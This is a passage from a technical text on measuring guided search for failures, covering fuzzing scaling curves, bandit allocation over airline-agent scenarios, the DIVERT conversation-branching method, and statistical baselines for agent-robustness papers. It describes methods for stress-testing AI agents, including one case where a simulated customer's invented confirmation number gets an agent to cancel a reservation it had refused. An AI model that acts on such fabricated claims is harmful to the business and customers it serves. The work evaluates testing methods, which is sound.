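The four-mode example assumed that each mode is a tenth as likely as the one before. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how real discovery curves flatten, using more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran Google's LibFuzzer for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs and 20 times on each of 25 programs that contain a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL ten times on each of six other programs, for at least four days per run.

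To estimate how much extra computing power would help, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines rather than running more machines. For example, a crash found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose by roughly the same amount. In eight-minute campaigns on the 25 vulnerable programs, a straight line relating additional vulnerabilities to doublings explained 97% of the variation. Each further vulnerability therefore required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, which Böhme and Falk suggest might be about two.

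The straight line follows from the formula for S(n). The chance of finding a particular bug with probability p per run grows almost in proportion to the budget at first, reaches about 63% after 1/p runs and then levels off. If there are m bugs for every factor of ten in probability, a budget ten times larger finds about m more bugs, so each additional bug requires multiplying the budget by about 10^(1/m). The four-mode example has m = 1, while doubling the budget for each additional bug corresponds to m = 3.3. Böhme and Falk produced the same line in a simulation of 1,000 bugs with probabilities spread over 32 doublings. They point out that the pattern disappears if all bugs are equally likely.

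The paper gives an imagined case in which Google goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five more bugs in a month. Finding another five would take 250 million machines. The paper also puts the chance of finding one more bug by doubling from 2.5 million to 5 million machines at about 15% or less. That seems too low, since five more bugs per hundredfold increase works out at about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

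Finding the same bugs again is much easier. With 512 machines, it took less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This result comes from dividing the times by 512, so it is not independent evidence about real machines. For agents, it implies that checking whether known failures have returned after an update takes far less computation than looking for new ones.

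Some of the AFL curves flattened even faster. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly after a slower period, and a three-month campaign had two separate straight-line phases. A flat stretch therefore doesn't prove that a campaign has found everything it can.

Both fuzzers use coverage guidance, so finding each new failure takes increasing effort even with guided search. Parallel guided fuzzers also need to share the useful inputs they find. In a preliminary experiment, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share these inputs did not scale much better than 32 unguided ones. However, each fuzzer's design stayed the same throughout the measurements. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher who commented on the paper, noted that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find individual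 bugs by orders of magnitude.

### How guided search changes the curve

The effect of guidance on the curve depends on which failure modes it makes more likely. The table applies three invented searches to the four modes from the start of this section:

- The *broad* search makes every mode three times as likely.
- The *slow* search acts like random sampling for 100 runs, then makes the three rarer modes ten times as likely.
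- The *narrow* search stays near its early finds, so the two most common modes become five times as likely and the two rarest become ten times less likely.

| Expected modes found after | Random | Broad | Slow | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 runs | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 runs | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 runs | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The broad search finds about half a failure mode more than random sampling at both 100 and 1,000 runs. The ratio of modes found falls from 1.29 to 1.18, but random sampling always needs three times as many runs to find as many modes. A paper could therefore truthfully report either that the advantage fades or that it stays the same, depending on the measure. The difference in the number of modes found shrinks only when few modes remain to be found.

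The slow search has no advantage after 100 runs but a large one after 1,000. The question planner in the meeting study by Khairy and colleagues and the deep Q-network in the driving tests also gained an advantage only after using part of their budgets. Shorter experiments might have shown no benefit from either method.

The narrow search finds more failure modes at first, but random sampling overtakes it after about 180 runs. Random sampling never catches up in the number of failing runs, because 55% of the narrow search's runs fail, compared with 11% of random ones.

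Curves can also cross in the other direction when guidance takes time. In Böhme and Paul's model, if a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, random testing leads at first, but the systematic method later overtakes random testing because it never tests the same group twice.

### Seventy airline scenarios

In the airline study by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, an early lead fades, partly because of the experiment's design. They recorded 824 runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 runs per scenario. Whenever a method chose a scenario, they gave it one of that scenario's recorded results instead of running the agent again, until none were left. They repeated this with 30 different shuffles.

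Uniform allocation takes the scenarios in turn. The best guided method at the smallest budget was Thompson sampling with the added regression on scenario features. A simpler rule picks a scenario at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. The table gives each method's total of failures weighted by impact, and the highest total possible if all the results were known in advance.

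| Runs | Uniform | Simple rule | Thompson sampling with features | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 205 | 215 | 250 |
| 100 | 124 | 382 | 375 | 470 |
| 300 | 372 | 830 | 906 | 1,006 |
| 700 | 858 | 1,056 | 1,054 | 1,057 |

With 50 runs, Thompson sampling reached 86% of the highest possible total and uniform allocation reached 25%. With 700 runs, they reached 99.7% and 81%. The ratio of their totals fell from 3.5 to 1.2, although the difference grew from 153 points at 50 runs to 534 at 300 before narrowing.

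All the methods find the same number of failures after 824 runs, because by then each has used every record. By 700 runs, uniform allocation has used 85% of the records and found most of the failures. A tester with a live agent could keep rerunning the worst scenarios, so the guided method's total would keep growing faster than the uniform method's, though the additional failures might not reveal anything new.

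Repeated failures also inflate the early lead. The study's cost figures imply that Thompson sampling had about 44 failures in 50 runs and uniform allocation about 22. Uniform allocation had tried 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures came from 22 scenarios. Thompson sampling's 44 failures could in principle have come from as few as three scenarios, since each can supply up to 17 runs. The published tables don't give the actual number.

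The guided method therefore found twice as many failing runs, not 3.5 times as many. The rest of its lead came from finding higher-impact failures, which averaged about 4.9 points each, compared with 2.9 under uniform allocation. The impact scores are fixed before testing starts, so a tester could favour high-impact scenarios without learning anything from earlier runs.

The regression on scenario features raised the total by 11 points at 50 runs and 10 at 100, with no detectable effect after that. Thompson sampling's way of exploring mattered more at larger budgets. The full method was 10 points ahead of the simple rule at 50 runs, 76 ahead at 300 and 46 ahead at 500. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say this is because the simple rule keeps choosing at random 10% of the time, while Thompson sampling explores less as its estimates become more certain.

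At 50 runs, the 24 scenarios that never failed took up 34% of the uniform budget and 2.8% of the guided one. At 700 runs, their share of the guided budget had risen to 23%, because few failing records remained. A tester who sees a similar rise in a real campaign could infer that a fixed list of scenarios has few failures left to find.

### Branching from the middle of a conversation

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces DIVERT, a method intended to find failures in more tasks without adding new tasks. DIVERT runs some complete conversations and saves the state of the agent, the simulated customer and the database before each customer message. A language model picks the message whose replacement is likely to change the agent's behaviour most. DIVERT then generates three alternatives, chooses the one least similar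 to the original and continues the conversation from that point. In one example, a customer without insurance invents a confirmation number, and the agent cancels a reservation it had originally refused to cancel.

Without branching, running more complete conversations soon exposed failures in few additional tasks. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent on 50 airline tasks, one conversation per task exposed failures in 32 tasks, two exposed them in 37, four in 40 and eight in 41. The next table compares complete conversations with branching when the agent generates similar numbers of tokens.

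| Runs per task | Agent tokens | Tasks with a failure | Failing tasks per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 complete | 715,000 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 2 complete, 2 branches | 658,000 | 40 | 6.1 |
| 6 complete | 1.1 million | 40 | 3.6 |
| 2 complete, 4 branches | 1.0 million | 43 | 4.3 |
| 8 complete | 1.5 million | 41 | 2.7 |
| 2 complete, 8 branches | 1.4 million | 44 | 3.1 |

Branching found three more failing tasks at the two larger budgets. The gap was wider with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Two conversations and four branches exposed failures in 38 tasks, while six complete conversations exposed failures in 33 and used slightly more tokens. Nakash and colleagues also include a table of results with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and Gemini as the customer. All nine counts of failing tasks in that table match the Gemini agent's counts, which looks like a copying error.

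With Llama 4 Maverick on telecom tasks, branching lost its lead as the budget grew. At 2.6 million tokens, branching had exposed failures in 106 tasks and complete conversations in 104. Both were at 107 tasks at 3.2 million tokens, and by 3.7 million tokens complete conversations had reached 110 and branching 108. Gaps of two tasks could easily be due to chance. But branches reuse the openings of a few earlier conversations, so they may eventually miss failures that depend on a different start.

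An ablation supports that explanation. With 12 runs per task, complete conversations exposed failures in 78 tasks on average across the three domains. When Nakash and colleagues replaced four of these conversations with branches but let the customer continue as usual, the number fell to 75. Asking for a more challenging message raised it to 80, and choosing the least similar alternative raised it to 81. The new failing tasks seem to come from the harder messages, while branching mainly saves tokens. The ablation didn't test complete conversations with an equally challenging customer, which might do as well or better.

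The token counts may also overstate how much branching saves. They include the text the agent generates but not the conversation history it must read at every turn. A branch skips the early turns, when the history is shortest, so it probably saves a smaller share of the tokens read than of the tokens generated.

The simulated customer may have caused some of the failures. A language model classified 25% of the altered airline messages and 28% of the original ones as not pursuing the task's stated purpose. If the customer asks for something else and the agent does it correctly, the final database can differ from the answer key, and the run then counts as a failure.

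## Which baselines an agent-robustness paper should report

DIVERT lacked a comparison that could show how much branching itself contributes. Similar gaps are common in research on guided testing. The best evidence of this comes from fuzzing, where researchers have compared guided methods for longer than in agent testing.

### What surveys of fuzzing research found

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't mention how many times each fuzzer was run, which probably means once. Of the 15 papers with repeated runs, 12 didn't report how much the results varied.

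To test whether such faults lead to wrong conclusions, Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version meant to find more crashes. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times per program, for 24 hours each. On the program nm, one AFL run found about 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800. The medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so a paper that ran each fuzzer only once could have wrongly concluded that AFL finds more crashes.

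The starting file, which a fuzzer mutates to make its first tests, mattered just as much. AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashes in nm as AFL when both started from an empty file. When both started from a small valid file, the median crash counts were 24 and 23.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences and found that 109 gave no measure of uncertainty and 34 did not compare against a relevant competitor or the tool they had built on. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that none of the fuzzing proposals it examined strictly followed all best practices.

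These problems also occur outside fuzzing. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) found that 16 of 107 software engineering papers from 2009 used randomized methods.

| Survey | Papers | Repetition | Papers with a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuri and Briand | 16, from 2009 | Half relied on a single run | 5 |
| Klees and colleagues | 32, from 2012 to 2018 | 17 gave no number of runs | 0 |
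| Schloegel and colleagues | 150, from 2018 to 2023 | 83 used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55 |

Practice in fuzzing seems to have improved after 2018, but most papers still used no statistical test.

### Results that did not reproduce

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. They chose papers that had caught their attention during the review, so these cases don't show how common such problems are. The table gives five of the cases as examples of how a comparison can go wrong.

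| Tool | Original study | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzJIT | Covered 16% to 33% more code than its competitor | Covered 2% to 12% less, possibly because the original study used an old version of the competitor |
| FishFuzz | Used its own instrumentation to measure every fuzzer's coverage | Covered 8.4% more of one program than a competitor when measured that way, but only 1.7% more with standard instrumentation |
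| MemLock | Found more "unique" crashes than AFL | Found three bugs on three programs, while AFL found four |
| EcoFuzz | Found more paths for the same number of tests | Usually covered less code than its competitors in the same time |
| DARWIN | Covered the most code on 15 of 19 programs | Covered the most code on 4 of 18 |

In agent testing, a baseline might use an older model, the oracle might read logs that only the guided method produces, or a paper might count failing runs when the reader wants to know the failure modes.

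### Seven baselines

Each baseline below tests a different explanation for a guided method's success. The last column shows whether each recommendation comes from the literature or is our inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Baseline | What beating it would show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling with the same search space, generator, constraints and oracle | Choosing tests helps | Arcuri and Briand recommend random search as a minimum; the matching conditions are partly an inference |
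| Evenly spread sampling | The gain is more than avoiding similar tests | Inference |
| The full method with its feedback replaced by random choice | Learning from results helps | Schloegel and colleagues used this baseline and recommend ablations |
| Unguided mutation of known failures | The gain is more than a good starting point | Inference |
| Repeated runs of unmodified tasks | Changing the environment exposes failures that repetition alone would not | Inference |
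| A simple bandit | The search does more than return to tasks that have already failed | Inference |
| Difficulty predicted in advance | Results from the agent add to what the task descriptions reveal | Inference |

**Random sampling** shows whether the problem needed a search. Arcuri and Briand cite an award-winning paper that used an evolutionary search to repair bugs. The search had a population of 40, but for half of the bugs it tried at most 41 candidates on average before finding a repair. It was therefore typically finding repairs in the random initial population, before evolution had begun. Agent campaigns are small enough for the same thing to happen. If 10% of random configurations fail, an initial population of 20 contains at least one failure 88% of the time.

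Guided search and random sampling must use the same generator, constraints and oracle. This was not the case in the MORLOT study, where a collision setting put the random baseline at a disadvantage. Schloegel and colleagues similarly recommend giving all fuzzers fair access to the same starting files and measuring their coverage the same way.

**Evenly spread sampling** covers the search space without using earlier test results. On the open car-control assistant, combinatorial testing achieved part of guided search's gain over random sampling without any feedback.

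**Replacing the feedback with random choice** keeps the rest of the method intact. DARWIN uses evolution to learn which kinds of mutation to apply most often. Schloegel and colleagues compared it with a version that changed these preferences at random, at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference in coverage. A small difference could still exist, but the experiment provides no good evidence that evolution helps.

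In an evolutionary search for agent failures, a tester could shuffle the fitness scores among the members of the population before selecting parents, while keeping mutation, crossover and the number of runs the same. If a language model plans the tests, the tester could attach each earlier result to the wrong configuration. Khairy and colleagues removed their planner entirely in the random version, which took away both the feedback and the model's general knowledge of what makes a question hard. Shuffling the results would take away only the feedback, so the tester could measure its effect separately.

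**Unguided mutation** matters when a search starts from known failures or from good examples. Klees and colleagues ran AFL with its coverage feedback switched off on FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Starting from an empty file, the unguided version found no crashes, while ordinary AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from one valid video, the unguided version found 5,000, compared with 102 for AFL and 129 for AFLFast. Changing the starting file therefore reversed the ranking by crashes, although the unguided version may not have found more distinct bugs. For an agent, the tester could take failures from earlier bug reports and randomly change one feature of each.

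**Repeated runs of unmodified tasks** measure how often the agent fails by chance. Suppose an agent fails 15% of the time on a task, and a search tries ten variations that don't affect this rate, running each once. There is about an 80% chance that at least one run fails. Without repeated runs of the original task, that failure looks like a successful attack.

**A simple bandit** reruns tasks that have failed before and creates no new ones. In the airline replay, the full method scored 153 points more than uniform allocation after 50 runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tested a rule that used only each scenario's observed failure rate, which gained 104 points over uniform allocation. Adding the fixed impact scores raised the gain to 143, so the more elaborate parts of the method added the last 10 points.

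**Predicted difficulty**, the approach that worked best for Asgari and colleagues, needs no runs of the tested agent. The predictions must use only information available before the first run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury follow this rule by taking their scenario features from the task definitions, so no outcome can leak into them.

Not every paper needs all seven. For example, a method that chooses from a fixed list of tasks makes no mutations, so unguided mutation isn't a useful comparison. If a paper can include only three baselines for a search that generates configurations, the three that would probably rule out the most alternative explanations are random sampling, the version with shuffled feedback, and repeated runs of unmodified tasks.

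### Giving each method the same budget

Suppose a guided search finds 12 failures in 200 runs. Each run costs $1.50, plus $1.00 to plan the test, so the campaign costs $500. Random sampling has a failure rate of 3%, so it finds 6 failures on average in 200 runs. The guided search seems twice as good.

But 200 random runs cost only $300. The full $500 buys 333 random runs, which find 10 failures on average. The guided search still finds more failures, but only 20% more instead of 100% more. If planning cost $1.50 per test instead of $1.00, the guided campaign would cost $600, and random sampling would also find 12 failures on average for that amount.

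Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, eight clearly gave the fuzzers unequal resources. In four of these, the new fuzzer had extra preparation time before the timed run. Another paper gave every fuzzer the same number of tests, which helps a fuzzer that takes longer to choose each one. For another 23 papers, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the resources were equal.

Comparing methods at equal cost can also favor the guided one. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report that their method found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure as uniform allocation per run, but five times as much per dollar, which implies that its runs were about 30% cheaper on average than those of uniform allocation. A paper should therefore record the actual cost of each run instead of assuming an average.

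Reporting runs, money and hours separately lets readers apply the result to their own limits. Money may not be the scarcest resource, as the meeting study showed.

### Counting tuning and training

In the example above, finding 12 failures by random sampling would cost $600, so the guided search saves $100 per campaign. If its developers spent $250 on trial runs to choose its settings, the search takes three campaigns to recover that cost. The same calculation applies to the runs used to train an adversary or a failure predictor. A paper can report this one-off cost separately and state how many campaigns would repay it.

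Schloegel and colleagues note that their count of unfair comparisons leaves out manual work, such as adjusting one fuzzer while leaving its competitor at default settings. Random sampling also has settings, including the probability of each tool fault and the mix of tasks. If the guided method's developers used 200 runs to tune it, a fair comparison would let the random baseline use the same number to adjust its settings. This is an inference. The tuned baseline should appear beside plain uniform sampling rather than replace it.

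Tuning a method on the same tasks used for the final comparison also makes it look better than it is. Schloegel and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation to divide the test programs into a training set and a validation set. Someone testing agents could tune the search on airline tasks and compare it with the baselines on retail tasks, or at least on airline tasks not used for tuning.

### What to report from each campaign

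A paper should report the failure rate under random sampling, with the number of runs and a confidence interval. For example, ten failures in 333 runs give an estimate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.5%. Readers can use this rate to check the random baseline against the formulas in earlier sections and to see how much a search could have improved on it. This recommendation is an inference from the driving and rare-event experiments.

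Discovery curves should cover the whole budget. Klees and colleagues ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast on nm, starting from three sample files. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of 4 crashes and AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFL had found 14 and AFLFast only 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so more six-hour trials would not have revealed the reversal. They recommend plotting performance over time and running each fuzzer for at least 24 hours. Agent campaigns have no equivalent standard length, but a paper's curve should extend at least to the budget it recommends.

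#### Campaigns that find nothing

Some campaigns end before finding a failure, and leaving them out of the average makes a method look much faster than it is. At a failure rate of 0.5%, random sampling needs 200 runs on average to find a failure, and 37% of 200-run campaigns find none. The campaigns that do find one take 84 runs on average.

Arcuri and Briand suggest first using Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, to compare the share of campaigns that succeed. If the shares are similar, researchers can compare how long the successful campaigns took to find a failure. They can also compare success rates at half the budget, which requires no new runs. A paper should state how many campaigns found nothing and never record those campaigns as having found a failure on the last run.

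#### Distinct failures

Papers should report both failing runs and distinct failures, because the two counts can give different winners. Klees and colleagues measured the difference on the program cxxfilt. They built 812 versions, one for each later change to the code, and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every version. When a fix stopped an input from crashing the program, they assigned that input to the bug the fix had repaired.

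AFL's own rule treated all 57,142 crashes as unique, but nearly all came from nine bugs. Grouping crashes by the last three function calls reduced the count to 595, still far more than the number of bugs. About 16% of these groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so keeping one crash per group could have discarded a real bug. AFLFast found significantly more crashes than AFL. It also found more bugs, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

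An agent developer could use repairs in a similar way. After correcting a misleading tool description, the developer would rerun all known failures and group those that stopped. Each failure would need several reruns, because it can disappear by chance. Changing a prompt can also alter behaviour unrelated to the original fault, so this method would be less reliable for agents than for cxxfilt.

Someone outside the research team should check a sample of the claimed failures. Schloegel and colleagues examined 339 entries from a public register of software vulnerabilities that 35 fuzzing papers had claimed as discoveries. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the details of the remaining 26% were not yet public.

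#### Fresh runs of each failure

Some configurations look bad only by chance, so a tester should rerun every claimed failure and leave the original run out of the new estimate. This recommendation is an inference from the mathematics of noisy results.

Suppose the tester reruns each failure five times and keeps those that fail at least twice. A configuration that fails 5% of the time would be kept in 2.3% of cases, and one that fails 50% of the time in 81%. In the $500 example, rerunning each of the 12 failures five times would cost another $90. Checking the random baseline's 10 failures the same way would cost $75. Rare failures can be real but may not recur in five runs, so the paper should list unconfirmed failures separately instead of deleting them.

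### Measuring the size of an advantage

Arcuri and Briand recommend the Vargha–Delaney effect size, Â₁₂, which earlier sections quoted for MORLOT and EvoSuite. It is the estimated chance that a campaign using one method beats a campaign using the other, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three guided campaigns find 4, 7 and 9 failure modes, and three random ones find 3, 5 and 7. There are nine ways to pair a guided campaign with a random one. The guided campaign wins six of these pairs and ties one, so the measure is 6.5/9, or 0.72. The general formula is

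Â₁₂ = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n,

where m and n are the numbers of guided and random campaigns, and R₁ is the sum of the guided campaigns' ranks when all the results are put in order. Here the guided ranks are 2, 4.5 and 6, which add up to 12.5, and the formula again gives 0.72.

The measure shows how often one method wins but not by how much. If every guided campaign found 101 failures and every random one found 100, the measure would be 1.0. A paper should therefore also report the difference in failures found, with a confidence interval for each. Arcuri and Briand give an example in which the measured effect is 0.54, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.59. The interval includes 0.5, which would mean no difference, so the data don't establish which method is better.

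The method with the better average can also lose most head-to-head comparisons. Suppose random sampling has a failure rate of 1%, so it finds its first failure after 100 runs on average, and a guided search always takes 85. Random sampling still finds a failure sooner in 57% of campaigns, because a few very long campaigns raise its average. Arcuri and Briand warn that the t-test and the Mann–Whitney U-test can lead to opposite conclusions for this reason, since the t-test compares averages and the U-test compares ranks. They generally prefer the U-test for randomized methods, and discuss the subject further in a journal article, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms* (2012).

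If a method is no better than any of seven baselines, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false success. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. A paper that claims success only if its method beats all seven baselines doesn't need this correction, because one false success isn't enough to support that claim.

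### How many campaigns are enough

With three campaigns of each method, the usual two-sided U-test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference. Six results can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these, every result from one method beats every result from the other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. It falls to 2.9% with four campaigns of each method and 0.8% with five. Schloegel and colleagues found 22 papers that used this test with five or fewer runs. They recommend permutation or bootstrap tests instead, but a permutation test also counts arrangements, so it has the same 10% limit with three campaigns of each method.

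With five campaigns, a t-test at the 5% level is likely to detect the guided search's advantage only if that advantage is large. The next table gives the approximate chance of detection in the $500 example, where random sampling finds 10 failures per campaign. It assumes that the number of failures varies only as much as it would if all runs were independent.

| Failures per guided campaign | 5 campaigns of each | 10 of each | 20 of each | 40 of each |
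|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14% | 26% | 48% | 78% |
| 15 | 52% | 87% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Five campaigns of each method cost $5,000 in total and would probably miss the 20% advantage. Forty of each cost $40,000, and even more may be needed because the runs in a guided campaign depend on one another. In the CARLA experiment by Kang and colleagues, the best fuzzer's standard deviation was 55% of its average. If it were 50% here, detecting the difference between 12 and 10 with 80% probability would take about 90 campaigns of each method.

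Published recommendations for the number of runs reflect what is practical in each field. Arcuri and Briand suggest thousands of runs where programs are fast, but acknowledge that this is impractical for some kinds of system testing. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, or a number calculated beforehand from the smallest difference that would matter. Calculating the number suits agents better. A team that would adopt a guided search only if it doubled the number of failures found could manage with five campaigns of each method, as long as guided campaigns don't vary much more than the table assumes.

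### Reducing the cost with recorded runs

At $500 a campaign, running a guided method and all seven baselines ten times each would cost $40,000. Many research groups can't afford this, but they can avoid most of the cost when the methods choose from a fixed list.

The tester can run every configuration on the list several times, store each result and its cost, and replay the records for any selection method, as in the airline study. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared six methods this way, with 30 repetitions of each and budgets of up to 700 runs. Without replay, the comparison would have taken up to 126,000 runs, or about $27,000 to $455,000 at the airline agent's prices. Their 824 recorded runs would cost about $180 to $3,000 at those prices.

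Replay also makes comparisons more precise. In each repetition, every method receives a given scenario's results in the same shuffled order, so when the researchers compare two methods, much of the luck affects both equally.

However, the 30 shuffles all reuse the same records, so they are not independent campaigns. If a scenario happened to fail in five of its six recorded runs, its failure rate looks high in every shuffle, even if the true rate is 50%. The confidence intervals therefore reflect the order of the records and leave out much of the uncertainty about the agent. A tester could include some of that uncertainty by resampling the scenarios and their recorded runs with replacement before each replay. A second batch of real runs would be a better check.

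Replay also assumes that the order of the runs doesn't affect their results. This could be false if the provider updates the model partway through, or if the agent remembers earlier conversations.

Newly generated configurations are a harder problem. Suppose a search finds that the airline agent mishandles refunds to expired cards, and next tries the same request with a tool timeout. Nobody has recorded that run, so the tester can't replay it. The tester could generate and run several thousand configurations in advance and let each method choose among them. This would test how well a method selects configurations but not how well it creates new ones, which may be the main contribution of an evolutionary search or a language-model planner. A statistical model could predict the missing results, but a smooth model might create the kind of pattern that a guided search exploits.

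These methods require some live campaigns, but researchers can reduce how many they need. Repeated runs of unmodified tasks, the simple bandit and predicted difficulty all use existing tasks, so they can share one set of recorded runs. The same random runs can serve as the baseline for several guided methods if the generator and the agent stay the same. Researchers can also divide the campaigns unequally between guided and random search. If the results of guided campaigns have twice the standard deviation of random ones and both kinds require the same resources, running twice as many guided campaigns as random ones gives the most precise comparison.

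Researchers could also save money by eliminating weak methods on a cheaper model and comparing only the best ones on an expensive model. A run of the airline agent costs about 17 times as much with Claude Opus 4.1 as with DeepSeek V3. The size of a method's advantage may not carry over between models, because it depends partly on how often each agent fails.

A team that can run only two or three live campaigns can still publish the failures it confirmed. Those failures are useful to the agent's developers, but they are not enough evidence that the search method found more than a simpler one would have.
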